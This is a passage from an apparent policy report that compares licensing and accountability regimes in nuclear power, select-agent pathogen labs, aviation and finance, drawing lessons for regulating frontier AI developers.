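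The fines penalised individual operators for sleeping at work, but individual penalties alone would have left the same managers in charge of the night shift. The NRC needed its authority over the plant licence to force a change in how the company was run.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurised water.

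The NRC had asked plants with this type of reactor about such cracks in August 2001. The operating company, FirstEnergy, assured it that earlier inspections had found no serious problem, although deposits of boric acid had hidden part of the lid. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC had the power to close the plant sooner, but the agency's inspector general later concluded that it held back largely to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses.

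The plant stayed shut for two years. In 2005, the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, then the largest fine it had ever imposed. In 2006, the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

Prosecutors also charged an engineering manager, a systems engineer and a contractor, none of whom was a control room operator. Juries convicted the manager and the systems engineer of deceiving the NRC and acquitted the contractor. The two who were convicted each got probation and a fine of less than $10,000. The NRC had barred the manager from the industry for five years, but its hearing board lifted the ban because it was not persuaded that the manager had known the statements were false.

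The operator's licence was of little use here because engineers and managers made the crucial decisions about what to inspect, what to tell the NRC and when to stop the reactor. Licensing only the people at the controls can miss those with the most influence over safety, but licensing everyone with some influence would cover a large part of the company.

### Britain and Canada

Britain licenses the company and leaves it to approve its own operators. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, only a corporate body can hold a nuclear site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches standard conditions to the licence, one of which requires the company to use suitably qualified and experienced people for any work that could affect safety. The company must also appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise the most important operations.

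The British regulator inspects how the company selects and trains these people, but it doesn't examine each one in advance. It can also tell the company that a particular person is unfit, and the company must then remove that person from the role.

Canada's system is closer to that of the United States. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission licenses the plant and certifies its reactor operators and shift supervisors for five years at a time. The certificate is compulsory, so it is in effect a licence.

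Britain has run commercial reactors for decades without licensing individual operators, so a working system of nuclear regulation does not require such licences. It is much harder to tell whether they make reactors safer. Most British reactors have used gas for cooling, most American ones use ordinary water and Canadian ones use heavy water, so their operators face different problems. The countries also differ in how many plants they have and how they inspect them, and serious accidents are too rare for anyone to isolate the effect of one rule.

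The American cases can't settle the question either. Three Mile Island and Peach Bottom show that licensed operators can fail, but we can't know how many accidents the examinations prevented, if any, by keeping some people away from the controls. A fair test would compare similar plants with and without individual licences, but the United States has required these licences at every plant.

### Part 53 and reactors that need little human help

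Part 53, a new set of rules for commercial reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Companies can use it instead of the older licensing routes, which the commission wrote mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water.

The new rules divide plants into two classes. Most of the requirements for individual licences remain for plants that rely on people to control an accident. They do not apply to a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", which can keep an accident within safety limits without human action. To qualify, a company must meet the tests in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, including showing that no credible human error could disable the plant's safety features and that no credible equipment failure would require someone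 to step in.

Staff at these plants receive a general licence, which a regulation grants to a whole class of people. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* gives it to anyone whose job may involve working the controls, as long as they follow the rules. Individuals do not apply to the NRC. Their company sends the NRC a list of its operators each year, according to a copy of the rule in CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*. For the individual, this is much closer to registration than to an ordinary licence.

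The NRC instead scrutinises the company's training. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, the NRC must approve the training and examination programmes before the company uses them, and must have the chance to observe the examinations. Anyone who fails a later examination has to stop work until they have retrained and passed. The NRC can still suspend the general licence for a particular person, for reasons such as a wilful violation or illegal drug use.

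The result resembles the British system, but only for plants where operators matter least to safety. This will limit what anyone can learn from the change in licensing, because if these plants have fewer accidents, the reason may be their design.

Under Part 53, the NRC examines and licenses people individually only if their mistakes could cause a disaster. If the machinery would prevent a disaster whatever they did, the NRC instead examines the machinery and the company that runs it.

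### How far the comparison with AI goes

A reactor operator works on a known design, with written procedures for normal operation and for emergencies. This makes the licence practical, because examiners can list the tasks, draw questions from the plant's own manuals and use a simulator to test how the applicant handles a broken pump. But the rules are tied to particular machines. In older guidance, the NRC acknowledged that its staffing requirements were based on how existing reactors worked, and that automation would probably change the size and duties of crews.

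Much less is fixed in training a frontier model than in running a reactor. Developers change their methods from one model to the next, and they often learn what a model can do only after training it. Unlike reactor operators, they have no simulator that reliably shows how the finished system will behave. They also have no single control panel whose operators would need a licence, so it would be hard to decide which machine learning engineers to certify.

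The United States started licensing commercial reactors in the 1950s, when it had very little experience of running them, and it rewrote many of the rules after Three Mile Island. A regulator can license a new technology before its design is settled, if it can change the licence conditions as it learns.

Plant licences also have a limitation as a precedent for AI, because closing one facility may not stop a model whose weights can run elsewhere. Closing Peach Bottom removed the danger of operators sleeping on duty because its reactor could not run anywhere else.

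The duties to keep accurate records and tell the regulator the truth are easier to transfer to frontier AI. They don't depend on a fixed design, and the NRC can enforce them against companies, licensed operators and people without a licence. A frontier AI regulator could hold an engineer personally responsible for falsifying a safety test without first deciding which engineers need a licence.

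## Pathogen laboratories: registered premises and vetted staff

The United States controls its most dangerous pathogens by approving both the premises where people handle them and each person with access. Anthrax, for example, is portable, like model weights and unlike a reactor. A researcher can carry it out of a laboratory in a pocket and grow more elsewhere.

The Federal Select Agent Program runs this system. "Select agents" are listed microbes and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates those that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates those that threaten animals or plants. The two agencies jointly regulate agents that threaten both people and animals.

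### What an organisation must do

The CDC's rules, in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (Part 73 of the federal health regulations), bar an organisation from possessing, using or transferring a listed agent without a certificate of registration. APHIS has similar rules for animal and plant diseases. Despite its name, the certificate is a licence, because the agencies review the application, inspect the laboratory and can refuse.

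Each certificate covers one location, which may be a room, a building or a group of buildings, and only the agents and activities listed on it. A university approved to study plague in one laboratory can't move the work to an unregistered room next door, or start studying Ebola, until the programme approves the change. The certificate lasts at most three years, and inspectors can arrive without warning.

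A few kinds of experiment need separate approval, such as making a listed microbe resistant to a drug that doctors might need to control it. The programme received only two requests for this approval in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and granted them.

Every organisation must also appoint a responsible official with the authority to make it follow the rules. The official must be physically present at the site and have each registered space inspected every year. In training material, the Federal Select Agent Program describes an organisation whose official and deputy were sometimes both out of town, so neither could respond promptly to an accident. If the official leaves, the organisation can keep working with its agents only if it appoints a government-approved replacement.

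### Vetting and competence

Under the U.S. Code, the organisation first decides who has a legitimate need to handle an agent. The FBI then does an electronic search of records on each person, called a "security risk assessment". Anyone able to get hold of an agent needs approval, even if they never do an experiment. Cleaners and repair workers can enter without approval only if an approved person escorts them continuously. Approval lasts up to three years.

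The FBI checks whether an applicant is what the law calls a "restricted person", according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. Restricted persons include people convicted of a serious crime, unlawful drug users and people in the country illegally. The government must refuse any restricted person, and it may refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism.

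These checks assess whether a person can be trusted, but not how well they do the job. The rules require "appropriate education, training, and/or experience", but leave the employer to judge it. The employer must train staff in safety, security and emergency procedures, repeat the training every year and record how it checked that they understood. No government examiner watches them handle a pathogen, whereas an American reactor operator usually has to deal with a simulated emergency in front of one. The FBI's check would pass a careless biologist with a clean record and fail an excellent one with an old conviction for a serious crime. Background checks on AI laboratory staff might produce similar results.

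Stricter checks apply to "Tier 1" agents, the ones most open to deliberate misuse, which include anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox. The government introduced these checks in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012). Employers must assess each person's suitability before giving them access and keep monitoring it afterwards. Workers must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could make access unsafe.

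The employer designs this programme. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on suitability, inspectors check at least that the programme has a formal description and that the staff involved have completed the training. They also read the records and interview staff, but the employer judges each worker's suitability.

Tier 1 laboratories need at least three physical barriers around the agents. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they do. A person also needs a Top Secret security clearance for unescorted access to smallpox virus.

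### The figures for 2024

The table gives the main figures from the latest annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers 2024.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Organisations registered at the end of the year | 230 |
| Of those, registered for Tier 1 agents | 119 |
| People with approved access at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| Approvals granted during the year, including renewals | 4,210 |
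| People refused | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

The programme refused 18 people and granted more than 200 approvals for each refusal. Of the 18, seven were in the country illegally, six had convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one fell into a mental health category. Four appealed, and all lost. The low refusal rate may mean that people who would fail don't apply, or that the check is too narrow to catch many of those who should worry an employer.

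The organisation found the material in one of the nine losses, and the programme attributed the other eight to poor record-keeping. The absence of thefts is weak evidence of security, because someone could take a trace of a culture and grow more without leaving a vial missing from the inventory.

A release means that a worker was exposed or an agent got past the main containment equipment, for example through a needlestick or a spill. No one fell ill from any of the 273 releases. Most of the known exposures happened outside the licensed laboratories. Unregistered organisations reported 190 of the releases, and 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up worked there. These organisations include hospital laboratories that discover a listed microbe in a patient's sample. Such laboratories need no registration if they report the discovery and promptly destroy the sample or pass it on.

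### Texas A&M and the power to suspend

In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne microbes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later reported that the worker had experience with the chamber but not with the bacterium. The FBI's check would not have revealed this lack of experience.

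The university should have told the CDC immediately. It did so only in April 2007, after a campaign group called the Sunshine Project asked for its records. The CDC stopped the university's work on brucellosis that month and all its work with select agents at the end of June. Inspectors then found more violations, including access by unapproved people and experiments the CDC had not authorised.

In 2008, the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty in the programme's history. The suspension probably mattered more to its scientists, since it stopped the work of even those who had done nothing wrong. The programme can now suspend part of a registration if the problems are limited, so that work can continue elsewhere in the organisation.

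### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

Thomas Butler was a plague researcher at Texas Tech University. In January 2003, just before the current system of approvals began, he reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing. After the FBI questioned him, he signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed them, but he later withdrew it.

Prosecutors brought 69 charges. A jury acquitted Butler of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts. Most concerned clinical trial payments that he had diverted from the university, and three concerned a mislabeled package of plague samples that he had sent to Tanzania without the required export permit. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

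Ordinary fraud and export laws were enough to punish Butler, so the government did not need to license scientists individually to prosecute one. But the case may have discouraged other scientists from reporting problems, since Butler's troubles began when he reported one. Arlen and Kraakman's concern that penalties can deter firms from looking for misconduct also applies to individuals deciding whether to report a missing vial. Leaders of the National Academies warned the attorney general that the prosecution could also discourage scientists from working on such diseases.

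### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample had come from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that used radiation to kill spores before sending them to other laboratories for research. A Defense Department review found live spores in 17 of the 33 Dugway batches it tested. The department eventually traced samples to nearly 200 laboratories, some abroad, but nobody fell ill.

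The review blamed weaknesses in the method rather than dishonest staff. Scientists didn't agree on how much radiation was needed to kill the anthrax, and Dugway's tests for survivors used too little of each batch. Dead anthrax is exempt from the rules, so once Dugway had wrongly declared a batch dead, the licensing system no longer applied to it and unregistered laboratories could receive it.

The programme tightened its rules on how laboratories kill agents in 2017. A laboratory must now test that its method works, review the method every year and investigate failures. The scientist in charge must sign a certificate for each treated batch, and a copy goes with any shipment. These rules address competence by regulating the procedure and requiring a signature, rather than by licensing the scientist.

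An Army investigation also recommended that Army leaders consider action against 12 people, including a brigadier general who had once commanded the site. As at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the failure involved managers as well as workers.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and had authorised access to the bacteria. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, maintaining that he had acted alone.

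Part of the case rested on genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask that Ivins kept. In 2011, a National Academy of Sciences panel found these similarities consistent with the FBI's account but said the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. The Justice Department replied that its conclusion also depended on other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory before the letters were posted. Some of his colleagues still doubted that he could have prepared the spores without anyone noticing. The FBI had also been wrong before, having spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, to whom the government later paid a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

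If the FBI was right about Ivins, the most damaging biological attack in modern American history came from an insider the Army trusted. The FBI's individual checks did not exist in 2001, but Ivins would probably have passed one. He had no criminal record, and his psychiatric treatment had not involved a court finding or committal that would have barred him. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later reviewed his records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance.

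The Tier 1 suitability checks are meant to catch problems of this kind, because colleagues may notice things that don't appear in criminal records. It is hard to tell how well the checks work, because insider attacks are so rare that years without one prove little, and employers rarely publish whom they turned away.

### When the list is out of date

The programme's rules apply only to agents on its list, which the regulators must review every two years. The SARS coronavirus killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003, but American laboratories did not have to declare their stocks of it until December 2012. The virus that causes covid is still not on the list, although hybrids of the two viruses were added in 2021.

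Regulators can also be slow to take agents off the list. In 2024, the three agents that laboratories most often registered with the CDC were all species of *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis. All three came off the list in January 2025, in a review for which APHIS had opened the docket in 2019. The infection that led to Texas A&M's suspension would therefore no longer fall under the programme. The same revision moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1.

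Weakened strains raise a similar problem. The programme can exclude a strain that it no longer considers a severe threat, which spares laboratories much work. In 2009, Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after catching plague from an excluded strain. The strain was weak because it couldn't easily absorb iron, but Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that overloaded his body with iron. The programme reports no deaths among laboratory workers from select agents since 2003, but that record doesn't cover excluded strains.

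The alternative is to define the danger by its properties, but scientists may then struggle to tell what the rules cover. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) describes this complaint about a new policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens. Even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would cause confusion. Like a list, a compute threshold for AI is clear but can go out of date.

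### The cost to research

A 2010 executive order, in a copy on CustomsMobile, noted concerns that the "cost and complexity of compliance" with the rules could discourage research. It told regulators to identify the most dangerous agents, which became Tier 1, so that the strictest security would not apply to every agent on the list.

Approval can take years. Of the seven new organisations that the programme approved in 2024, one had applied in 2019 and another in 2022. Registered organisations also needed approval for 960 changes in 2024, or about four each, and more than half of these only revised the description of a research project. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations gave up their registrations. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, which could mean that their research had changed or that they had decided registration wasn't worth the trouble.

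Dias and colleagues tried to measure the rules' effect in a 2010 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that more scientists published on anthrax and Ebola after the rules tightened in 2002, so the rules had not driven people out of the field. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in federal research money as before. Some of that increase may have come from the surge in funding after the anthrax letters rather than from the rules.

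The regulators reply that they can cut the burden without giving up control. When APHIS proposed its part of the latest revision in 2024, it argued that the changes would save laboratories money while "maintaining adequate program oversight". The proposal also added duties to report discoveries of select agents and to verify the safety of high-containment laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program says that in 2025 it issued 88 per cent of its 164 final inspection reports within its target of 30 business days. Prompt reports help laboratories waiting to hear what they must fix, but not new applicants waiting years to begin.

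## Aviation and finance: duties on firms and on named people

Aviation and finance license far more people than nuclear power or pathogen research does. Pilots and stockbrokers need personal permission to work, as do senior bank executives in Britain. Regulators in both industries can't do all the checking themselves, so they also rely on firms to check their own products or staff.

### Approvals for the design, the factory, the airline and the pilot

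In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately approves an airliner's design, the system for building it, the airline that flies it and the pilots. It calls these approvals certificates, but they are in effect licences.

The type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency first decides which rules apply to the aircraft, and can add special conditions for unusual features. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that the aircraft meets each rule, through tests, analysis, inspections or simulations. The main safety checks and flight tests begin only after that.

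The production certificate lets the manufacturer build copies of the approved design. The FAA audits the manufacturer's organisation, factory and quality system, and lists the products it may make. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a company can't transfer this certificate, which lasts until the company surrenders it or the FAA ends, suspends or revokes it. A manufacturer without a production certificate can build aircraft for up to six months after the design approval, but must offer each aircraft to the FAA for inspection. Every finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

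An airline needs an air carrier certificate and must fill certain posts with qualified people, including a director of safety, a director of operations and a chief pilot. It must also name an "accountable executive", who controls the money and staff for its operations and is ultimately responsible for safety. The FAA extended this requirement to large manufacturers in 2024.

Airline captains generally need at least 1,500 hours of flying, a rating for each type of large aircraft they fly, and regular medical examinations. Unlike a reactor operator's licence, a pilot's certificate remains valid when the pilot changes employer. The new airline must still train the pilot on its aircraft, and the quality of that training depends partly on what the manufacturer has disclosed about them.

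### Company staff who act for the FAA

The FAA lets some manufacturers carry out checks on its behalf, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing has a unit for this work. Its members are Boeing employees, but they represent the FAA when they approve something.

The arrangement gives the FAA the help of people who know the aircraft well, but their employer loses money when they refuse to sign. The FAA (2020) proposed fines of $1.25 million over allegations that included managers in South Carolina putting undue pressure on members of the unit. The FAA (2025) later reported that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

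The regulator also needs staff to supervise delegation. A 2015 audit, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, criticised the agency for having no comprehensive way to work out how many it needed.

The FAA can take back work it has delegated. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality. In September 2025, it began a trial in which Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found similar production quality in both sets of weeks and let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates in July 2026.

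This was a better test than most regulators attempt, although Boeing knew which weeks were its own. It also covered only the last check in production, after most chances to find a fault had passed. A regulator that let AI developers' staff certify safety tests could make a similar comparison by repeating a sample of the tests itself.

### What Boeing told the FAA about the 737 MAX

In the part of the 737 MAX case that led to criminal charges, the problem was incomplete information from Boeing rather than delegation, since the FAA made the decision itself.

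The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. A group at the FAA had to decide how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need to fly the MAX. The group didn't learn of an important change to MCAS, and it removed all mention of the software from its 2017 report. American airlines had to base their training on that report, so their pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS either. Bad sensor data set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

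In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and, on the same day, agreed to defer the prosecution for three years and to drop it if Boeing kept to certain terms. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing admitted responsibility for the deception, which prosecutors attributed to two of its technical pilots. The prosecutors concluded that senior managers had not facilitated it, and gave this as one reason for not appointing an independent monitor. Other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the change to MCAS, but the agency's training group did not know about it.

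The table compares Boeing's commitments in 2021 with those in a second agreement, the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

| Commitment | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Compensation for victims' families | $500 million | A further $444.5 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1,770 million | None |
| Spending on compliance, quality and safety | No set amount | At least $455 million |
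| Total | $2,513.6 million | $1,143.1 million |

The criminal penalty in the 2021 deal was less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion settlement figure that news reports often cited. It equalled the amount Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding training in full-flight simulators. With a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the expected fine would have been about $122 million, half of what Boeing saved. But the crashes cost Boeing far more than the fine. In January 2020, it put the cost of the MAX's grounding at more than $18 billion.

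### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX and led the team that dealt with the FAA's training group. In October 2021, a grand jury indicted him on six counts of fraud. Prosecutors alleged that he had discovered the change to MCAS in November 2016 and deliberately kept it from the FAA and from Boeing's customers.

The case against Forkner was weaker than Boeing's admissions might suggest. FlightGlobal reported that two counts were dismissed a month before the trial. Testimony on the other four took less than three days. According to CBS News, Forkner's lawyers told the jury that he was a scapegoat for officials at Boeing and the FAA who wanted to avoid blame. The jury acquitted him on all four counts on 23 March 2022, which the Department of Justice now notes at the top of its announcement of the charges, *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical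 Pilot Indicted for Fraud*.

The jury had to decide only whether prosecutors had proved that Forkner himself committed fraud against the airlines, so the acquittal did not establish that Boeing had been honest with the FAA. Boeing had admitted that its employees deceived the agency and had accepted blame for it, but the acquittal left no employee convicted of that deception.

Prosecutors charged nobody more senior over the deception. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, later paid $1 million to settle a civil case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That case concerned what he told investors about the MAX's safety after the crashes, not what Boeing had told the FAA beforehand.

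### The 2025 agreement and the courts

The three-year deferral was due to end on 7 January 2024. On 5 January, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. In May, prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.

Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because it gave the court too little say in choosing the monitor. The 2025 agreement that replaced it dropped both the guilty plea and the monitor, and instead required Boeing to hire a compliance consultant who would report to prosecutors for two years. Boeing could also count money it had spent since July 2024, ten months before the agreement, toward the compliance and safety spending it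 promised.

O'Connor granted the government's request to dismiss the charge in November 2025, despite his objections. *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), a Volokh Conspiracy post by a lawyer for the victims' families, quotes O'Connor's conclusion that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He also called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession. But he decided that a judge could not refuse a dismissal just because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest.

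The families appealed. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), three Fifth Circuit judges held that the government had respected the families' right to consultation, and that the court had no power to review whether the dismissal was wise. Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reported in May that the court had declined to rehear the case.

Before Boeing signed the 2021 agreement, it had created a safety committee on its board and made its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the business units. Prosecutors said in 2025 that Boeing had since taken considerable steps to improve its compliance programme, some of them under closer FAA supervision. The 2021 agreement may have helped, since it committed Boeing to keep improving that programme, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the FAA's supervision.

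### A limit on production

The FAA acted much faster than the courts after the door plug failed. It grounded 171 aircraft within hours. On 24 January 2024, less than three weeks after the accident, the FAA (2024) announced that it would not let Boeing expand MAX production until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. Boeing could make no more than 38 a month.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, attributed the blowout to poor manufacturing and safety oversight at Boeing and ineffective FAA inspections, Newsday reported. Four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Punishing whoever left them out would not have fixed the system that let the aircraft leave the factory without them.

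In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for hundreds of quality violations and for the pressure on the member of Boeing's unit. A production limit can cost far more. At an illustrative price of $50 million an aircraft, selling four more each month would bring in $200 million a month.

The limit made little difference at first because Boeing's output in 2024 was well below it (Fortune, 2025). It mattered more as production recovered. The FAA raised it to 42 a month in October 2025, after inspecting the production lines, and supported a further rise to 47 in May 2026. Boeing had once hoped to build 57 a month at its factory in Renton, near Seattle. According to a Seattle Times report carried by AviationPros, its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said it could not do so with its current safety and quality processes and was opening another line in Everett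 instead. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that the Everett line still needed an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft.

The production limit shows what a regulator can do with a licence short of revoking it. Closing Boeing's factories would have hurt airlines, suppliers and thousands of workers who had done nothing wrong, so the threat would not have been very credible. A limit on growth was easier to impose and to keep in place until Boeing improved.

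### Registering brokers

In American finance, both the firm and the individual need permission. A firm that buys and sells securities for customers must usually register with the SEC and join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the industry funds and the SEC oversees. The firm's brokers must also register with FINRA. Although it is called registration, this is a licence, because FINRA can reject applicants.

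A broker needs a sponsoring firm and must pass a general examination and another for the particular job. Supervisors take further examinations. When a broker leaves, the firm has 30 days to tell FINRA why. Anyone can look up a broker's employers, customer disputes and disciplinary record on BrokerCheck, a free website.

FINRA can fine or suspend brokers, or bar them from working for any of its member firms in any role. In 2018, it barred 386 people and suspended 472, together roughly one in 730 of the approximately 630,000 registered brokers, and expelled 16 firms. The annual numbers have fallen since. Someone who loses a broker's registration may still be able to sell insurance, which the states license separately.

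### Advisers who move to another firm

BrokerCheck covers almost every broker, so researchers can use it to see what happens to people after misconduct. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used it to follow about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. They counted events such as regulatory penalties, dismissals after allegations of wrongdoing, and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award.

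About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 per cent did. Around a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. An adviser with past misconduct was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

Employers did punish misconduct, but other firms undid some of the punishment by hiring advisers who had lost their jobs. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year, which implies that almost three-quarters of advisers were still in the industry a year after their misconduct. Among advisers who left a firm without misconduct, 52 per cent found another job in the industry within a year, so a bad record was only a modest handicap. Advisers who moved after misconduct tended to earn less and to join firms that already employed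 more people with misconduct records.

The records are an imperfect measure of misconduct, because a firm may settle a complaint to avoid the expense of fighting it and plenty of misconduct never comes to light. But the strong link between past and future misconduct suggests that the records contain useful information, which many employers had and chose to ignore. Employers might also ignore a public register of machine learning engineers, particularly when skilled people are scarce.

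Under a rule that took effect in 2022, FINRA can require a firm with an unusually high number of such records to set money aside or accept other restrictions. The rule gives firms a reason to care about whom they hire, without barring everyone who has ever settled a complaint.

### Britain's rules for senior managers

Britain's current system grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. Several banks had failed or needed rescuing, but by 2013 the regulator had fined only one senior banker over a failure, Peter Cummings of HBOS, who paid £500,000. A parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, and recommended making individual executives responsible for particular parts of a bank.

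The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Before they take up their posts, the most senior people, such as the chief executive and the head of risk, need approval from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is in charge of. Larger firms must also produce a map of these responsibilities, so that every important area has someone responsible for it.

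If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area, but it must show that the manager failed to take steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament originally meant to reverse the burden of proof, so that managers would have had to show they had acted reasonably. The government dropped this plan before the rules took effect, after critics called it unfair.

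Some staff below the senior managers, such as traders and financial advisers, could seriously harm customers or the firm through their work. They don't need the regulator's approval, but the firm must certify at least once a year that each is fit for the job, and must ask previous employers for references covering the past six years. Almost all other staff, apart from those in support roles such as catering, must follow basic rules of conduct.

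The regulators have completed only a handful of cases against senior managers. The best known involve Jes Staley, former chief executive of Barclays, and the chief information officer of TSB, a British retail bank. In 2018, while Staley still ran Barclays, the regulators fined him about £640,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2025, a tribunal upheld a ban on him, with a fine of £1.1 million, for misleading the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

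The small number of cases could mean that managers are behaving better or that the regulators are reluctant to bring cases. In a PRA survey published in 2020, about 95 per cent of firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is some evidence that managers are behaving better, but firms have an incentive to tell their regulator that its rules work.

The firms have complained about the cost. In July 2025, the Treasury proposed reforms intended to halve the burden, including cutting the number of posts that need advance approval and removing the certification rules from statute so that the regulators could design something simpler. The FCA and PRA proposed smaller changes that did not need new legislation, and planned to introduce them in 2026. One would give firms 12 weeks to apply for approval of a temporary replacement when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, whereas the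 existing rule requires them to obtain approval within that time. Senior managers would still have the basic duty to take reasonable steps.

### TSB's computer migration

In April 2018, TSB moved the accounts of about five million customers from computers run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new system. The data arrived intact, but the system did not work properly. Up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts online, some for weeks, and TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in compensation.

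SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Banco Sabadell, had built the system and was to run it. SABIS depended on dozens of other suppliers. A review by the law firm Slaughter and May later found that important performance tests had covered only one of the system's two data centres.

In December 2022, the FCA and PRA fined TSB £48.65 million. Four months later, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, after a 30 per cent discount for settling. Abarca was the senior manager responsible for the bank's technology, including the services it bought from SABIS.

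The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly supervised its supplier, SABIS. TSB had already postponed the move in 2017, which should have prompted doubts about SABIS, but Abarca did not ensure that the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the work. Before the final decision to go ahead, SABIS gave a written assurance that it was ready. That assurance rested partly on what the other suppliers expected to do, rather than on work they had finished, and Abarca did not get enough evidence to support it.

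The PRA expected Abarca to ask for proof from a supplier that had good reasons to sound confident, not to find every fault in the system himself. The supplier belonged to the same parent company as the bank, which probably made it harder to challenge.

The case offers only limited support for the regime. Abarca already had a statement of responsibilities when the migration failed, so having a named manager did not prevent the failure. Abarca's fine came five years later and was about one six-hundredth of the bank's. TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, left in September 2018 and was not fined.

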